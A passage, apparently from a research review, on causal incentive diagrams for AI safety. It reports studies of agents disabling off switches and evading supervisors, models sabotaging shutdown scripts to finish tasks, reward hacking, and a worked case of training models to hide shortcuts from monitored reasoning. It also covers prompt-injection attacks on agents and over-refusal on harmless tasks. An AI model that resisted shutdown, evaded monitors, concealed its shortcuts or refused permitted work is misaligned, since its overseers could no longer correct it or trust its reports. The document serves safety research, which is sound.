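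The ordinary diagram has three variables: the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues give each of these a "mechanism", a second variable that fixes how the first depends on its causes. The mechanisms are the mouse's policy, the iciness of the floor and the usual location of the cheese. The experimenter then proceeds as follows:

1. Hold everything fixed except two variables, change one of them and see whether the other responds. If it does, draw an arrow. Do this for every pair in both directions, including the mechanisms.
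2. To separate goals from means, cut a variable off from its effects. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so its position was only a means. It adapts to the location of the cheese for its own sake, so getting the cheese is a utility.
3. To confirm that a variable is a decision, cut it off from its own effects. If the mouse's choice no longer moves it, the mouse has no reason to adapt to anything.

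Kenton and colleagues prove that this recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions. Two are especially demanding: agents must respond optimally to every change, and the experimenter must be able to make any variable depend on its causes in any way.

The number of experiments also grows quickly with the number of variables. The mouse example has six variables, counting mechanisms, and so 30 ordered pairs. For each pair, the experimenter may have to try every setting of the other variables. Ten yes-or-no variables would require up to 90 × 256 = 23,040 comparisons, even without counting their mechanisms. Kenton and colleagues point out that faster procedures exist, though these usually need further assumptions.

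Experiments on mechanisms are particularly hard to run on machine learning systems. A trained policy is usually frozen, so it won't adapt when its environment changes. Kenton and colleagues therefore treat the whole training process as the agent, so the experimenter must retrain the system after each change and wait for its behaviour to settle. With a recommender, the experimenter would also have to change how people's opinions respond to posts, which no company can do to its users.

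Researchers can experiment on simulated users, and Kenton and colleagues expect their method to be most useful where experiments are easy to run, as in software. But a simulation contains only the channels its programmers included. Learning from raw data instead is also difficult. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) concludes that learning robust causal representations from correlated, low-level sensors is "practically intractable" when researchers can perform only a limited number of interventions.

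The procedure also needs a list of variables to start from. If the experimenter leaves out the cheese, the algorithm labels the mouse's position as its goal. If the experimenter lists only posts and clicks, the algorithm returns the two-node recommender diagram, which is correct for those two variables. Experiments can therefore reveal missing arrows between the listed variables, but they can't reveal that a variable is missing from the list. Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to include whatever they are concerned about, such as a user's preferences, provided they know how to measure and change it. The advice is sensible, but it leads modellers to include preferences only if they are already concerned about them.

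*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) adds that whether the algorithm finds an agent can depend on how the experimenter draws the same system. The algorithm finds an agent in a model of the mouse that includes its mechanisms as separate variables, but finds none in essentially the same model without those variables.

#### One diagram, two verdicts

*Discovering Agents* re-examines a diagram that the method's own developers had published. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues proposed scoring a recommender on the clicks predicted by a model of each user's original opinions, instead of on actual clicks. Their diagram had no path from the user's later opinions to the score, so according to the method's criterion, the recommender had no incentive to change those opinions.

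Kenton and colleagues, who include Everitt, pointed out that this depends on where the predictions come from. Suppose the company trained the user model on past clicks, as is common. The predictions for polarising posts will then reflect clicks from people whose opinions those posts had changed, as in Christiano's example of the predictor and the chooser. If people reacted to posts differently, the data would be different, and so would the predictions and the recommender's choices. By the definition of an agent, the recommender is then influencing opinions in a goal-directed way. The original verdict could stand if the company derived the predictions another way.

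The ordinary diagram is the same in both cases. Only a diagram that includes the mechanisms shows the difference, as an extra arrow from how users react to how the system predicts clicks. Kenton and colleagues wrote that the example "casts doubt on the reliability of graphical incentive analysis" and on several papers that had applied it. They concluded that an analyst can trust the graphical criteria only when no mechanism, apart from an agent's policy, depends on another mechanism. They consider this assumption reasonable in many cases, though it fails for any predictor trained on data about the people it will affect.

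This is good evidence for the charge of circularity. The people who knew the method best drew a diagram that omitted a dependence they were not thinking about, and the criterion gave them false reassurance. The case also shows that a stricter way of drawing diagrams can expose such a mistake. Kenton and colleagues found this one by reasoning about what an experiment would show, without running it.

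### Reading the diagram from the agent

An agent that has learned to exploit a channel may have a model of it even if its designers don't know it exists. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, acknowledge that causal models are hard to learn and that some researchers therefore doubt that safety methods that need them are practical. They reply that a sufficiently capable agent must already have learned such a model, and that people can extract it.

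Their theorem concerns an agent that keeps making good decisions when its environment changes. The agent knows what has changed but gets no practice in the new conditions. A doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a new drug is in this position. The doctor can't experiment on the patients, and so must know how the drug affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms.

The lawn sprinkler example shows how an outsider could recover such knowledge from an agent's decisions. Suppose the agent scores a point for guessing correctly whether the grass is healthy. An experimenter tells it that, with probability v, somebody has killed the grass, and that otherwise somebody has switched the sprinkler on, which makes the grass healthy 90% of the time. The probability of healthy grass is then 0.9 × (1 − v). An optimal agent guesses "healthy" until this probability falls to 0.5, at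 v = 4/9, or about 44%. Someone who sees only the guesses can calculate the 90% from the value of v at which the guess changes. If the causal arrow ran from grass to sprinkler instead, switching the sprinkler on would leave the grass healthy half the time, and the agent would change its guess as soon as v rose above 0.

Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all decision problems of the type they consider, an agent's optimal decisions under every such change determine the full causal graph upstream of its utility and the probabilities. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the recovered model is slightly wrong and may lack some weak arrows. They demonstrate this in simulations of 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables.

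The 2024 theorem doesn't cover the problems that matter most for incentive analysis, those in which instrumental control incentives can arise. It assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect its utility through the environment. A guess about the grass satisfies this condition, but the recommender's choice of posts doesn't, because posts affect clicks through opinions. An instrumental control incentive, on opinions or any other variable, requires a path of this kind from decision to utility. Richens and Everitt expected to be able to extend the theorem, since the assumption mainly simplified their proofs. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up called *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, where "mediation" is the technical term for such a path.

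Carey also argues that real AI systems can't respond well to every possible change in their environment, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that they have a full causal model. Even when a system has this causal knowledge, Carey adds, it may be spread over thousands or millions of weights, making it hard for people to extract.

#### What behaviour reveals about a world model

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a related result for agents that pursue many goals in one unchanging environment. A world model here means the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. The analyst recovers it by giving the agent goals that can be met in either of two ways and observing which one it pursues.

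For example, an agent might have to bet on whether ten attempts at an action will produce at most k successes or more than k. If each attempt has a 70% chance of success, a competent agent bets on "more than 6" rather than "at most 6", but on "at most 7" rather than "more than 7". The value of k at which it switches shows that the chance is about 70%, and more attempts would give a more precise figure.

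In the theorem, p is the true probability of a transition, n is the largest number of successive sub-goals the agent can handle, and δ is its failure rate relative to the best possible agent. The error in the recovered probability is at most:

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition with a probability of 0.5 and an agent that succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible one, the error in the estimated probability is at most about 0.11 if the agent can handle 51 sub-goals in a row, and at most about 0.03 if it can handle 501. Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error.

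The result is attractive for safety because the recovered model gets more accurate as the agent gets better at long tasks, which is also when multi-step reward hacking becomes a concern. Richens and colleagues list avoiding problematic incentives as one use for such a model. They also prove that the guarantee does not hold for agents that optimise only the immediate result. Such an agent can perform perfectly without learning any transition probabilities, so no procedure could recover them from its policy.

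The original proof also assumed a finite environment, an agent that observes it in full, and a policy with no randomness. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed the last two assumptions and showed that the result also holds for less general agents.

A predictive model need not contain the arrows, which is a more serious limit for incentive analysis. Suppose each state of the recommender's environment records a user's opinions and clicks from the same visit. The recovered model would then contain the same information as the company's logs, which can't show whether opinions affect clicks. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that almost any set of transition probabilities is compatible with an arrow in either direction between two variables in the same state. The model would be more informative if opinions changed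 on one visit and affected clicks on the next, because the order in time would then distinguish the two directions.

With both theorems, the analyst also has to choose what to ask about. To use the 2024 procedure to learn how opinions affect clicks, somebody has to vary the opinions and tell the agent about the change. Looking inside the agent may avoid this. Carey recommends testing whether leading systems contain causal models, as researchers have done with programs that play chess and Othello. Richens and Everitt describe the Othello work, in which a network trained only to predict legal moves learned to represent the board. When researchers altered that representation, the predicted moves changed to match.

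Those researchers already knew what an Othello board was when they looked for a representation of one in the network. Richens and colleagues note that other interpretability methods search a network for features without starting from a list. Such a method might find a variable that the analyst had forgotten, but neither theorem provides a way to do this.

### Letting a language model draw the diagram

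Language models contain much information about what can go wrong on a phone or in a code repository, so they might also suggest nodes that an analyst would miss. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025) had language models draw causal influence diagrams for their own tasks. The model receives the user's instruction and a list of available actions, then builds a diagram with functions based on the PyCID library. It labels each utility node as concerning helpfulness or safety, for example "Illegal action (safety)". An automatic check looks for structural faults such as loops and disconnected parts, but not for wrong or missing arrows.

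The researchers then convert the diagram to text and put it at the start of the agent's prompt. They tell the agent to find its current stage in the diagram and to consider how it could act more safely and helpfully. After each step, the model can revise the diagram.

On RedCode-Exec, a benchmark with 4,050 tests of risky code, every model refused more often with the diagram than with an existing safety prompt, and fewer attacks succeeded.

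| Model | Refusals, safety prompt | Refusals, diagram | Successful attacks, safety prompt | Successful attacks, diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30.8% | 46.9% | 54.2% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 26.0% | 48.2% | 45.7% | 33.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 42.3% | 50.7% | 42.9% | 37.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 22.3% | 34.8% | 59.9% | 52.1% |

The diagrams also made agents more cautious on harmless tasks. In a benchmark of mobile phone tasks, the success rates of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on low-risk tasks fell by up to 14%, mainly because the agents asked for the user's consent before reading text messages. In AgentHarm, a third benchmark, agents also did worse on harmless tasks that resembled harmful ones, such as buying distilled water on the dark web. Hahm and colleagues consider refusing such tasks appropriate. Each action cost about three times as much as with the baseline prompts.

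On the phone benchmark, GPT-4o refused 80.0% of the high-risk tasks when it could revise its diagram as it worked, but only 37.1% when it had to keep the first version. In one task, the user told the agent to follow Brian's suggestion in a text message. The first diagram showed no danger, and the model added the risk only after reading the conversation, which was about planning a theft. On RedCode-Exec, where the danger is already visible in the code, revision raised the refusal rate by only half a percentage point. A diagram drawn from a description of the task thus missed many of the risks that appeared later. The extra refusals can't all be attributed to better diagrams, though, because revising also gives the model another chance to think about safety at every step.

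Attackers can also exploit a model's ability to revise its diagram. When a message on the phone contained malicious instructions, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-72B sometimes added incorrect nodes to their diagrams. With the diagram, Gemini resisted 1 of 10 such attacks, Qwen resisted 3, GPT-4o resisted 7, and Claude resisted all 10.

All four models date from 2024 and are far behind the leading models of late 2026, so these error rates are weak evidence of how well a current model would draw a diagram. The experiment's design is a more lasting limitation. Hahm and colleagues use the diagram as a prompt and never apply an incentive criterion to it. Applying one would not reveal the agent's actual incentives, because the diagram's utility nodes represent what the agent ought to achieve or avoid, not what its training rewarded. The improvement might come from the causal arrows, or just from making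 the model spend more effort on what could go wrong.

### Building diagrams from tested parts

Analysts might make fewer mistakes if they didn't have to build every model from scratch. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) presents a way to join small causal models of decisions into larger ones. These models resemble structural causal influence models, but some variables can be open inputs, with no equation or probability attached. Two models can be joined where a variable from one is an open input of the other, and the shared variables form a "bridge". Researchers can reuse a smaller model in several larger ones and test it against data separately from the rest.

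Benthall and Lujan's first example is a consumer who decides how much to spend this year and next. This year's spending affects next year only through savings, so savings are the bridge between the two years. They then suppose that people get used to spending, so that spending a lot this year makes the same amount less satisfying next year. This year's spending now affects next year's satisfaction through both savings and habit, so the bridge has to include both.

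Splitting a model like this can also make it much easier to solve. If each half has 100 possible policies and the bridge has 5 possible values, a simple search considers about 600 options instead of 10,000. The shortcut requires that, once the second half's decisions and observations are known, the bridge gives no further information about the second half's utility. Analysts can check this with d-separation, but the check uses the arrows they have drawn, so it can't reveal a channel they left out of both halves.

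A library of parts would help Carey's designer. Someone could measure how posts affect opinions, someone else could measure how opinions affect clicks, and a company could combine the results instead of running every experiment itself. The habit example also shows how such a library could fail. If the part that predicts clicks takes only posts as input, it can't be connected to a part that models opinions. It might pass every test against data on posts and clicks and still lead an analyst to the diagram with no opinions node. Benthall and Lujan's examples come from economics and have a single decision-maker, so they don't demonstrate the approach on AI training setups, where the parts would include users, overseers and other AI systems.

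### A blind test

These proposals make it easier to check or complete a diagram once somebody has listed the right variables. Theorems can't show whether analysts tend to list them, because that depends on how people behave. The MONA experiments can't show this either, because their designers knew each hack in advance.

A blind test could show whether the diagram requires knowing the answer in advance. One team would collect training setups in which agents have developed unexpected ways to earn reward, or would train new agents and keep the results secret. Analysts would receive only what a designer knows before training: the objective, the inputs, the available actions and a description of the environment. They would draw a diagram and record which incentives the criteria permit or rule out. A control group would spend the same time listing possible failures without a diagram. Language models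 could take part in either group.

For each failure, the organisers would check whether the diagram contained the variable that the agent exploited, whether it had the necessary arrows, and whether the criterion flagged the incentive. A missing variable would support the charge of circularity. A missing arrow would suggest that analysts need experiments like those of Kenton and colleagues. The organisers would also have to count false alarms, since an analyst could catch every failure by drawing arrows between all the variables. Having several analysts work on the same setup would help, because the disputed recommender diagram suggests that even experts can read one system in two ways.

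If analysts using diagrams anticipated more failures than the control group, with a similar rate of false alarms, the diagrams would be helping them notice channels they would otherwise forget. If both groups missed the same failures, the diagrams would mainly be recording what the analysts already knew.

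## Whether trained models follow the incentives the diagrams show

Even a complete and correct diagram describes an optimal agent, and training rarely produces one. In the original recommender example, an optimal recommender shows polarising posts, which get 14 clicks instead of 10. A trained recommender might show balanced posts anyway, for any of three reasons:

- It isn't optimal. It has the information it needs to see that polarising posts get more clicks, but makes poor use of it.
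- It pursues something other than its training reward. For example, it might have learned to favour short posts because these happened to do well in training.
- Its training never explored the profitable behaviour. It never showed anyone a polarising post, so it never learned what such posts earn.

A recommender that optimises its score poorly, or has never tried polarising posts, is less dangerous than the diagram suggests, at least until further training changes that. A recommender with a different goal can be more dangerous. Suppose its designers use a path-specific objective to remove the incentive to change opinions, but the recommender has learned to pursue long visits, and users with extreme opinions stay longer. The learned goal then gives the recommender an incentive to change opinions, even though the designers' proof still holds for the score they wrote.

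### Reward and goals

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reinforcement learning usually does not produce an agent that tries to maximise its reward, though textbooks often describe agents this way. The training algorithm uses reward to change a model, making certain actions more likely in certain situations. The model need not represent the reward or have it as a goal.

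In Turner's example, a trainer presses a button whenever an AI puts rubbish in a bin. The AI learns to recognise rubbish, pick it up and put it away. Later it works out that the button controls its training. It could press the button itself, but its decisions depend on what it has learned so far, which is about rubbish. It also has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would make the AI care about the button instead.

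Turner answers the objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward by arguing that it selects just as strongly for anything that correlates with reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours agents that seek reward, agents that seek the goal and agents that seek red things. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce animals that pursue fitness as such.

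Turner also addresses the theorems that guarantee an optimal policy, which require the agent to keep trying every action in every situation. A real agent that did so would soon destroy itself. A person who never tries a drug won't become addicted to it, however rewarding it would be. Similarly, an agent that never tampers with its reward gets no training signal in favour of tampering.

The essay covers policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of a model's actions directly. Turner had not yet analysed what happens when a language model is pretrained on text first. Today's language models are trained on a great deal of text about rewards before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have thoughts about reward that reinforcement learning could strengthen. Others dispute the essay's general claim. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted to the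 forum LessWrong, cites the writer gwern's argument that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms.

Defenders of incentive analysis can accept most of Turner's argument, because their definition of an incentive doesn't depend on the model's goals. On their view, the diagram shows which behaviour optimisation pressure favours. If a recommender sometimes shows polarising posts and those posts earn more clicks, training will make it show them more often, even if nothing in the recommender represents clicks. MONA relies on the same reasoning, since it withholds the credit that would reinforce a multi-step hack, whatever the agent's goal is.

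Optimisation pressure could even teach a model to conceal its shortcuts without giving it any goal of concealing them. Suppose a shortcut adds b to a model's reward, and its developers subtract a penalty of p if its written reasoning mentions the shortcut:

- No shortcut: 0
- Shortcut, mentioned: b − p
- Shortcut, not mentioned: b

If b and p are both positive, the model scores highest by taking the shortcut without mentioning it. The path from the model's decision to the penalty runs through the written reasoning, so the diagram permits an incentive to control what the reasoning reveals. Training could produce this concealment simply by making reasoning that mentions shortcuts less common, as Turner's account would suggest.

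The defenders' reply works for behaviour that training has tried and scored, but it is weaker once training stops. Two recommenders could choose exactly the same posts on the training platform even if one had learned to pursue clicks and the other to provoke outrage. They would behave differently on a new platform where outrage drives users away, and nobody could tell from the diagram of their training which recommender had learned which goal.

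### What happens when people override an agent

The choice of learning algorithm also affects which incentives an agent follows. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) studied agents whose chosen actions may be changed before they are carried out, for example by a supervisor. Such an agent could earn more reward by hiding from the supervisor or disabling its off switch, and Langlois and Everitt examined which algorithms learn to do this.

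Three of the four algorithms they tested were Q-learning and two versions of Sarsa, which differ in how they estimate the value of an action. Let r be the immediate reward, γ a discount on later rewards, and Q(s′, a′) the estimated value of taking action a′ in the next state s′. The algorithms move their estimates towards different targets:

- Q-learning: r + γ × (the highest Q(s′, a′) for any action a′)
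- Virtual Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent's policy picks next
- Empirical Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually carries out next

Overrides affect only the last of these targets. The fourth algorithm, an evolution strategy, evaluates whole policies rather than individual steps. It favours policies with the highest total reward, so anything that changes the total, including overrides, affects which policies it favours.

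In the main test, an agent chose whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality, but a random 10% of the time it ended up in the other one. It could complete the task properly, which earned 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, or exploit a flaw in the reward, which earned 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Whenever the agent entered reality, a supervisor first checked whether its policy would exploit the flaw in the simulation. If so, the supervisor aborted the real task and the agent received a penalty of 3.

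The table shows what each algorithm learned in all 100 training runs, with the average reward that follows from the rules.

| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | reality | exploits | tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | reality | exploits | tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploits | tries to exploit | 0.6 |
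| Evolution strategy | reality | completes | exploits | 2.7 |

An agent that chose reality and always completed the task would average a reward of 1.8. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa earned much less because they acted as if the supervisor didn't exist, and the supervisor kept catching them. Empirical Sarsa learned to avoid the place where the supervisor intervened. The evolution strategy produced a policy that behaved well in the simulation but, in reality, exploited the flaw. Langlois and Everitt argue that the agents with the lowest reward may be the most desirable, since they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

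Experiments in two small gridworlds showed that ignoring overrides has a drawback. In one, the agent could disable an off switch. In the other, it could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky, while empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. Each algorithm treated interference from a supervisor and from whisky the same way, either allowing for both or ignoring both.

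The researchers explained these differences by drawing different diagrams for the same environment. They used a diagram to represent what the algorithm optimises, which may differ from how the environment works. The diagram for Q-learning has no arrow from the supervisor's rule to the agent's actions, so it permits no incentive to evade the supervisor. The diagram of the real environment does permit one, and an analyst who used it for every algorithm would have wrongly warned about two of them.

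This is good evidence that diagrams can predict how trained agents behave, if the analyst knows which assumptions are built into the learning algorithm. But the environments were tiny, and the convergence proofs require the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, a condition Turner considers unrealistic. The tests also didn't include the policy-gradient methods that developers commonly use to train language models.

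### How hard language models try

A language model that doesn't follow an incentive may be unable to, or it may simply not make full use of its abilities. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these explanations. They compared how well a model does at a task with how well it would do if it used all its relevant abilities:

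goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) ÷ (score with full use of abilities − random score)

Suppose a model has to build a tall tower. Random choices would give an average height of 15 cm, full use of its abilities would give 18 cm, and the model's tower reaches 17 cm. Its goal-directedness is (17 − 15) ÷ (18 − 15), or about 0.67. A weak model can still score 1 if it makes full use of its abilities.

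The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a simulated world with three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. There were four tasks:

- Information gathering: build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements of their heights.
- Cognitive effort: given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible.
- Planning and execution: work out such a division and build it, although 20% of actions go wrong at random and irrelevant text from Wikipedia appears 20% of the time.
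- Combined: do all of this without knowing the heights at the start.

The researchers first tested each ability separately to find out what a model could achieve. For the tall tower, they asked the model only to measure one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made the same errors and always stacked the two blocks it measured as tallest. They ran each model 30 times on each task and subtask for every number of blocks, and used 10,000 simulations to estimate its potential.

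Most of the models fell short of that potential on some tasks, especially those that required gathering information. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and got readings of 9.65, 5.26, 10.17, 10.29 and 11.32 cm. No block could be taller than 10 cm, so three of those readings were too high. The model wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but it took no more and built a poor tower.

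Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness, and the researchers couldn't be certain that either fell short of it. GPT-4 and GPT-4o could build a requested arrangement almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but did no better than other models when they also had to plan it. Gemini 2.0 Flash built somewhat better towers when told to "really go for it", but they were still well short of what it could have built. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests the measure captures a fairly stable trait.

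The study is direct evidence that language models can fail to act on an advantage available to them. However, it measured effort towards a goal given in the prompt, not towards the reward used in training. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may also have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. A model that stops measuring early might therefore be doing what it was trained to do, and its low score would then reflect a different goal rather than a lack of effort. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers left out reasoning models because these often invented the environment's replies. The results are therefore weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026, which often complete much longer tasks.

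Later work also tries to examine the model's internals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that consistent failure may reflect limited ability rather than a missing goal. The researchers first tested an agent's capabilities, then varied its environment and searched its internal activations for information about the goal. The agent coped with changes that left the task equally difficult, but irrelevant cues that resembled goals affected its behaviour.

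A model can also represent an incentive without acting on it. Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026), in *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, gave four open-weight models 144 simple two-player games. For each game, they calculated how much the payoffs favoured the move that game theory recommends, assuming an opponent who chose at random. A simple classifier could detect from each model's activations whether the payoffs favoured that move. But after controlling for the payoffs, they found that a stronger internal signal was reliably associated with choosing the move more often only in the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5. In that version, each standard deviation increase in the signal was associated with choosing the move about 5 percentage points more often. The version without instruction tuning made almost the same choices but showed no such relationship.

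### What behaviour in one setting reveals about another

If two models behave alike for different reasons, observing them in one setting may not be enough to predict them in another. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that this problem remains even under generous assumptions. They assume that the agent maximises a utility outsiders can observe, and that both the agent and the outsiders know the effect of each of its actions in its training environment. The outsiders then try to determine which actions they can rule out when something in the environment changes.

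In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. In training, A leaves 40% of patients healthy and B leaves 60% healthy. The AI then moves to patients who also take a second drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to a particular level. Only 40% of the training patients had that level. The AI's world model determines what it expects to happen to the others, and at least two world models fit the training data perfectly:

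| | Healthy with A | Healthy with B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In training | 40% | 60% | B |
| With the second drug, one world model | 20% | 80% | B |
| With the second drug, another world model | 80% | 40% | A |

Among the 40% of training patients who already had the new blood pressure, half would be healthy with A and all would be healthy with B, so the success rate across all patients is at least 20% for A and 40% for B. Nobody has seen how the other 60% would respond at the new level, and the AI could predict that anywhere from none to all of them would be healthy. Its estimated success rate could therefore be anywhere from 20% to 80% for A and from 40% to 100% for B. B's estimated advantage could be anywhere from −40 to +80 percentage points, so an observer can't rule out the AI choosing either one.

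For a change like this one, and with no further information about the patient, an observer can rule out an action only if some other action is better even in the least favourable case. In symbols, let z be the value that the change imposes on a variable. An observer can rule out action d* if there is another action d for which:

P(success and z, under d) > P(success and z, under d*) + 1 − P(z, under d*)

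The left side is the lowest success rate the agent could expect from d, and the right side is the highest it could expect from d*. In the example, B's minimum is 40% and A's maximum is 80%, so the test fails.

Bellot and colleagues then relax their assumptions, which shows how some of the differences between real and ideal agents would make behaviour harder to predict. If an agent notices only large differences in utility, an observer can rule out an action only when another is better by a sufficient margin. If the medical AI's beliefs about its training environment are slightly wrong, the range for B's advantage widens to between −55 and +88 points. If the AI pursues its own notion of health, and this agrees with the real one in at least 90% of healthy cases, the range is −64 to +82. If nobody knows how its goal relates to real health, its behaviour in training can't be used to predict which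 treatment it will choose.

Observers can narrow the range of actions an agent might take by watching it in several environments, or by using knowledge of the causal structure, such as where hidden common causes might be. But if they know only that some variable will behave differently, not how, they can't rule out any action. They also can't learn from behaviour alone whether an AI considers its decisions fair, at least if fairness depends on what would have happened to the same person in a different group.

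These are limits on what an observer can guarantee, so they allow for every world model that fits the data, however unlikely. Training probably makes some world models more likely than others, and real systems may be easier to predict than the theorems imply. Even so, a diagram of the training environment is not enough to predict behaviour after release. An analyst also needs to know how the new environment works and how the agent believes it works.

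### Why Gemini resisted shutdown

Shutdown tests on leading models offer a more realistic check. In 2025 Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, found that some models sabotaged a shutdown script so they could finish a set of maths problems. According to its report, *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, clearer instructions reduced this behaviour but did not always stop it. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved similarly.

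In Google DeepMind's version, the model ran a command to receive each maths problem. After the third problem, it learned that running the command again would shut it down before it could submit its answers. The researchers counted the model as compliant only if it ran the command immediately, so saving its work first counted as non-compliance. They ran 1,000 trials with each set of instructions:

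| Instructions | Compliance |
|---|---|
| No mention of shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same priority, but the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |

The model also complied every time the shutdown came after it had submitted its answers. When it failed to comply despite a warning, it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to complete its task or avoid losing its progress. Google DeepMind concluded that the cause was probably ambiguous instructions and not a drive for self-preservation, although the experiment couldn't rule out a mild preference for survival.

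The study doesn't use a causal diagram, and *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) lists it under Google DeepMind's interpretability research, separately from its causal work. Explaining the results by incentives is therefore an interpretation that the researchers didn't make themselves. If the utility is the number of problems the model answers, the diagram permits an instrumental control incentive on the shutdown, because the model's action affects whether it shuts down, which in turn affects how many answers it submits. That path disappears when the shutdown comes after the answers, and in the study the resistance disappeared too. Telling the model that shutdown takes priority changes the utility instead of removing the path.

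A similar disagreement arose in the comments on the study. One reader objected that preventing a shutdown to finish a task is exactly the instrumental reasoning that worries safety researchers, even if clear instructions can override it. One of the researchers accepted that the model might reason this way about a particular task, but saw no evidence that it had acquired a general tendency to preserve itself. The diagram supports only the narrower claim about a particular task, because the incentive it permits ends once the task is finished.

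One weakness of this reading is that it takes the utility from the prompt, whereas most incentive analysis takes it from what training rewards. The study doesn't report how training scored such conflicts. Behaviour also depended on details that no diagram of the task would contain. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* describes more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. The models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it appeared in the system prompt than when it appeared in the user's message, even though its position doesn't change what a model would gain by finishing the problems.

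### Telling the gaps apart

Researchers could settle more of this by training models in environments where they control the arrows. They would build pairs of environments that differ only in whether a particular path to reward exists, and record what the diagram predicts before training starts. They would also vary how much the path pays. Where a path pays but a trained model doesn't use it, further tests could identify the reason:

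1. Instruct the model to use the path. If it can't, it lacks the ability.
2. Add a few examples of the profitable behaviour to its training. If the behaviour then spreads, training had failed to explore it.
3. Offer the model a choice between reward without the completed task and the completed task without reward. Turner uses this choice to define an agent that optimises reward. If the model reliably prefers the task, it has learned a different goal.

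The researchers would then have to repeat the tests in new environments, because Bellot and colleagues showed that good predictions in one setting guarantee little about the next. If models usually took the paths that led to high reward, assuming optimality would be a reasonable approximation. If they often ignored these paths, the diagrams would flag many incentives that models don't act on, though designers could still use the diagrams to rule incentives out. It would be worse if models trained without a path to reward used that path in a new environment, because they would have learned a goal that restored an incentive designers had removed from the training objective.

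## How far frontier labs have taken it up

Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, could run such training experiments on their own systems. They could also use the diagrams to choose between training methods, as the first papers proposed. Google DeepMind has the longest record with the method because its researchers helped invent it. Two summaries of its safety work, from 2024 and 2026, show how its interest has changed.

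### Google DeepMind in 2024 and 2026

Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024), in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, described the work of the company's main team on existential risk from AI. Over the previous year and a half, the team had made three "big bets":

- amplified oversight, which helps people supervise systems whose work they could not judge unaided
- frontier safety, which includes testing models for dangerous capabilities
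- mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computations inside a neural network

Causal incentives were not among them, although Shah and colleagues gave the topic its own heading, "Causal Alignment", and called it a long-running stream of research. They wrote that it continued to inform safety measures that manage an agent's incentives, such as those based on process supervision, in which an overseer judges how a system works as well as what it produces. They also suggested using it to design checks on whether an agent behaves consistently over long periods, since existing checks covered only short ones. They did not name a model or training run that the causal work had changed, and "inform" could refer to anything from a formal proof to an informal discussion.

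By July 2026 the team was concentrating more on "landing things in production", as Shah and Farquhar put it. It had helped add probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to the defences against misuse of Google's Gemini models. It had also worked with Google's security teams to monitor the AI agents the company uses internally.

The 2026 summary gives causal alignment one paragraph, which does not use the word "incentive". The stated aim is now to understand agency more deeply, especially how much experiments can reveal about an agent's beliefs, goals and intentions. It gives two examples, the proof that general agents contain world models and the tests of goal-directedness in language models. Shah and Farquhar hope this work will lead to practical tools for AI agents.

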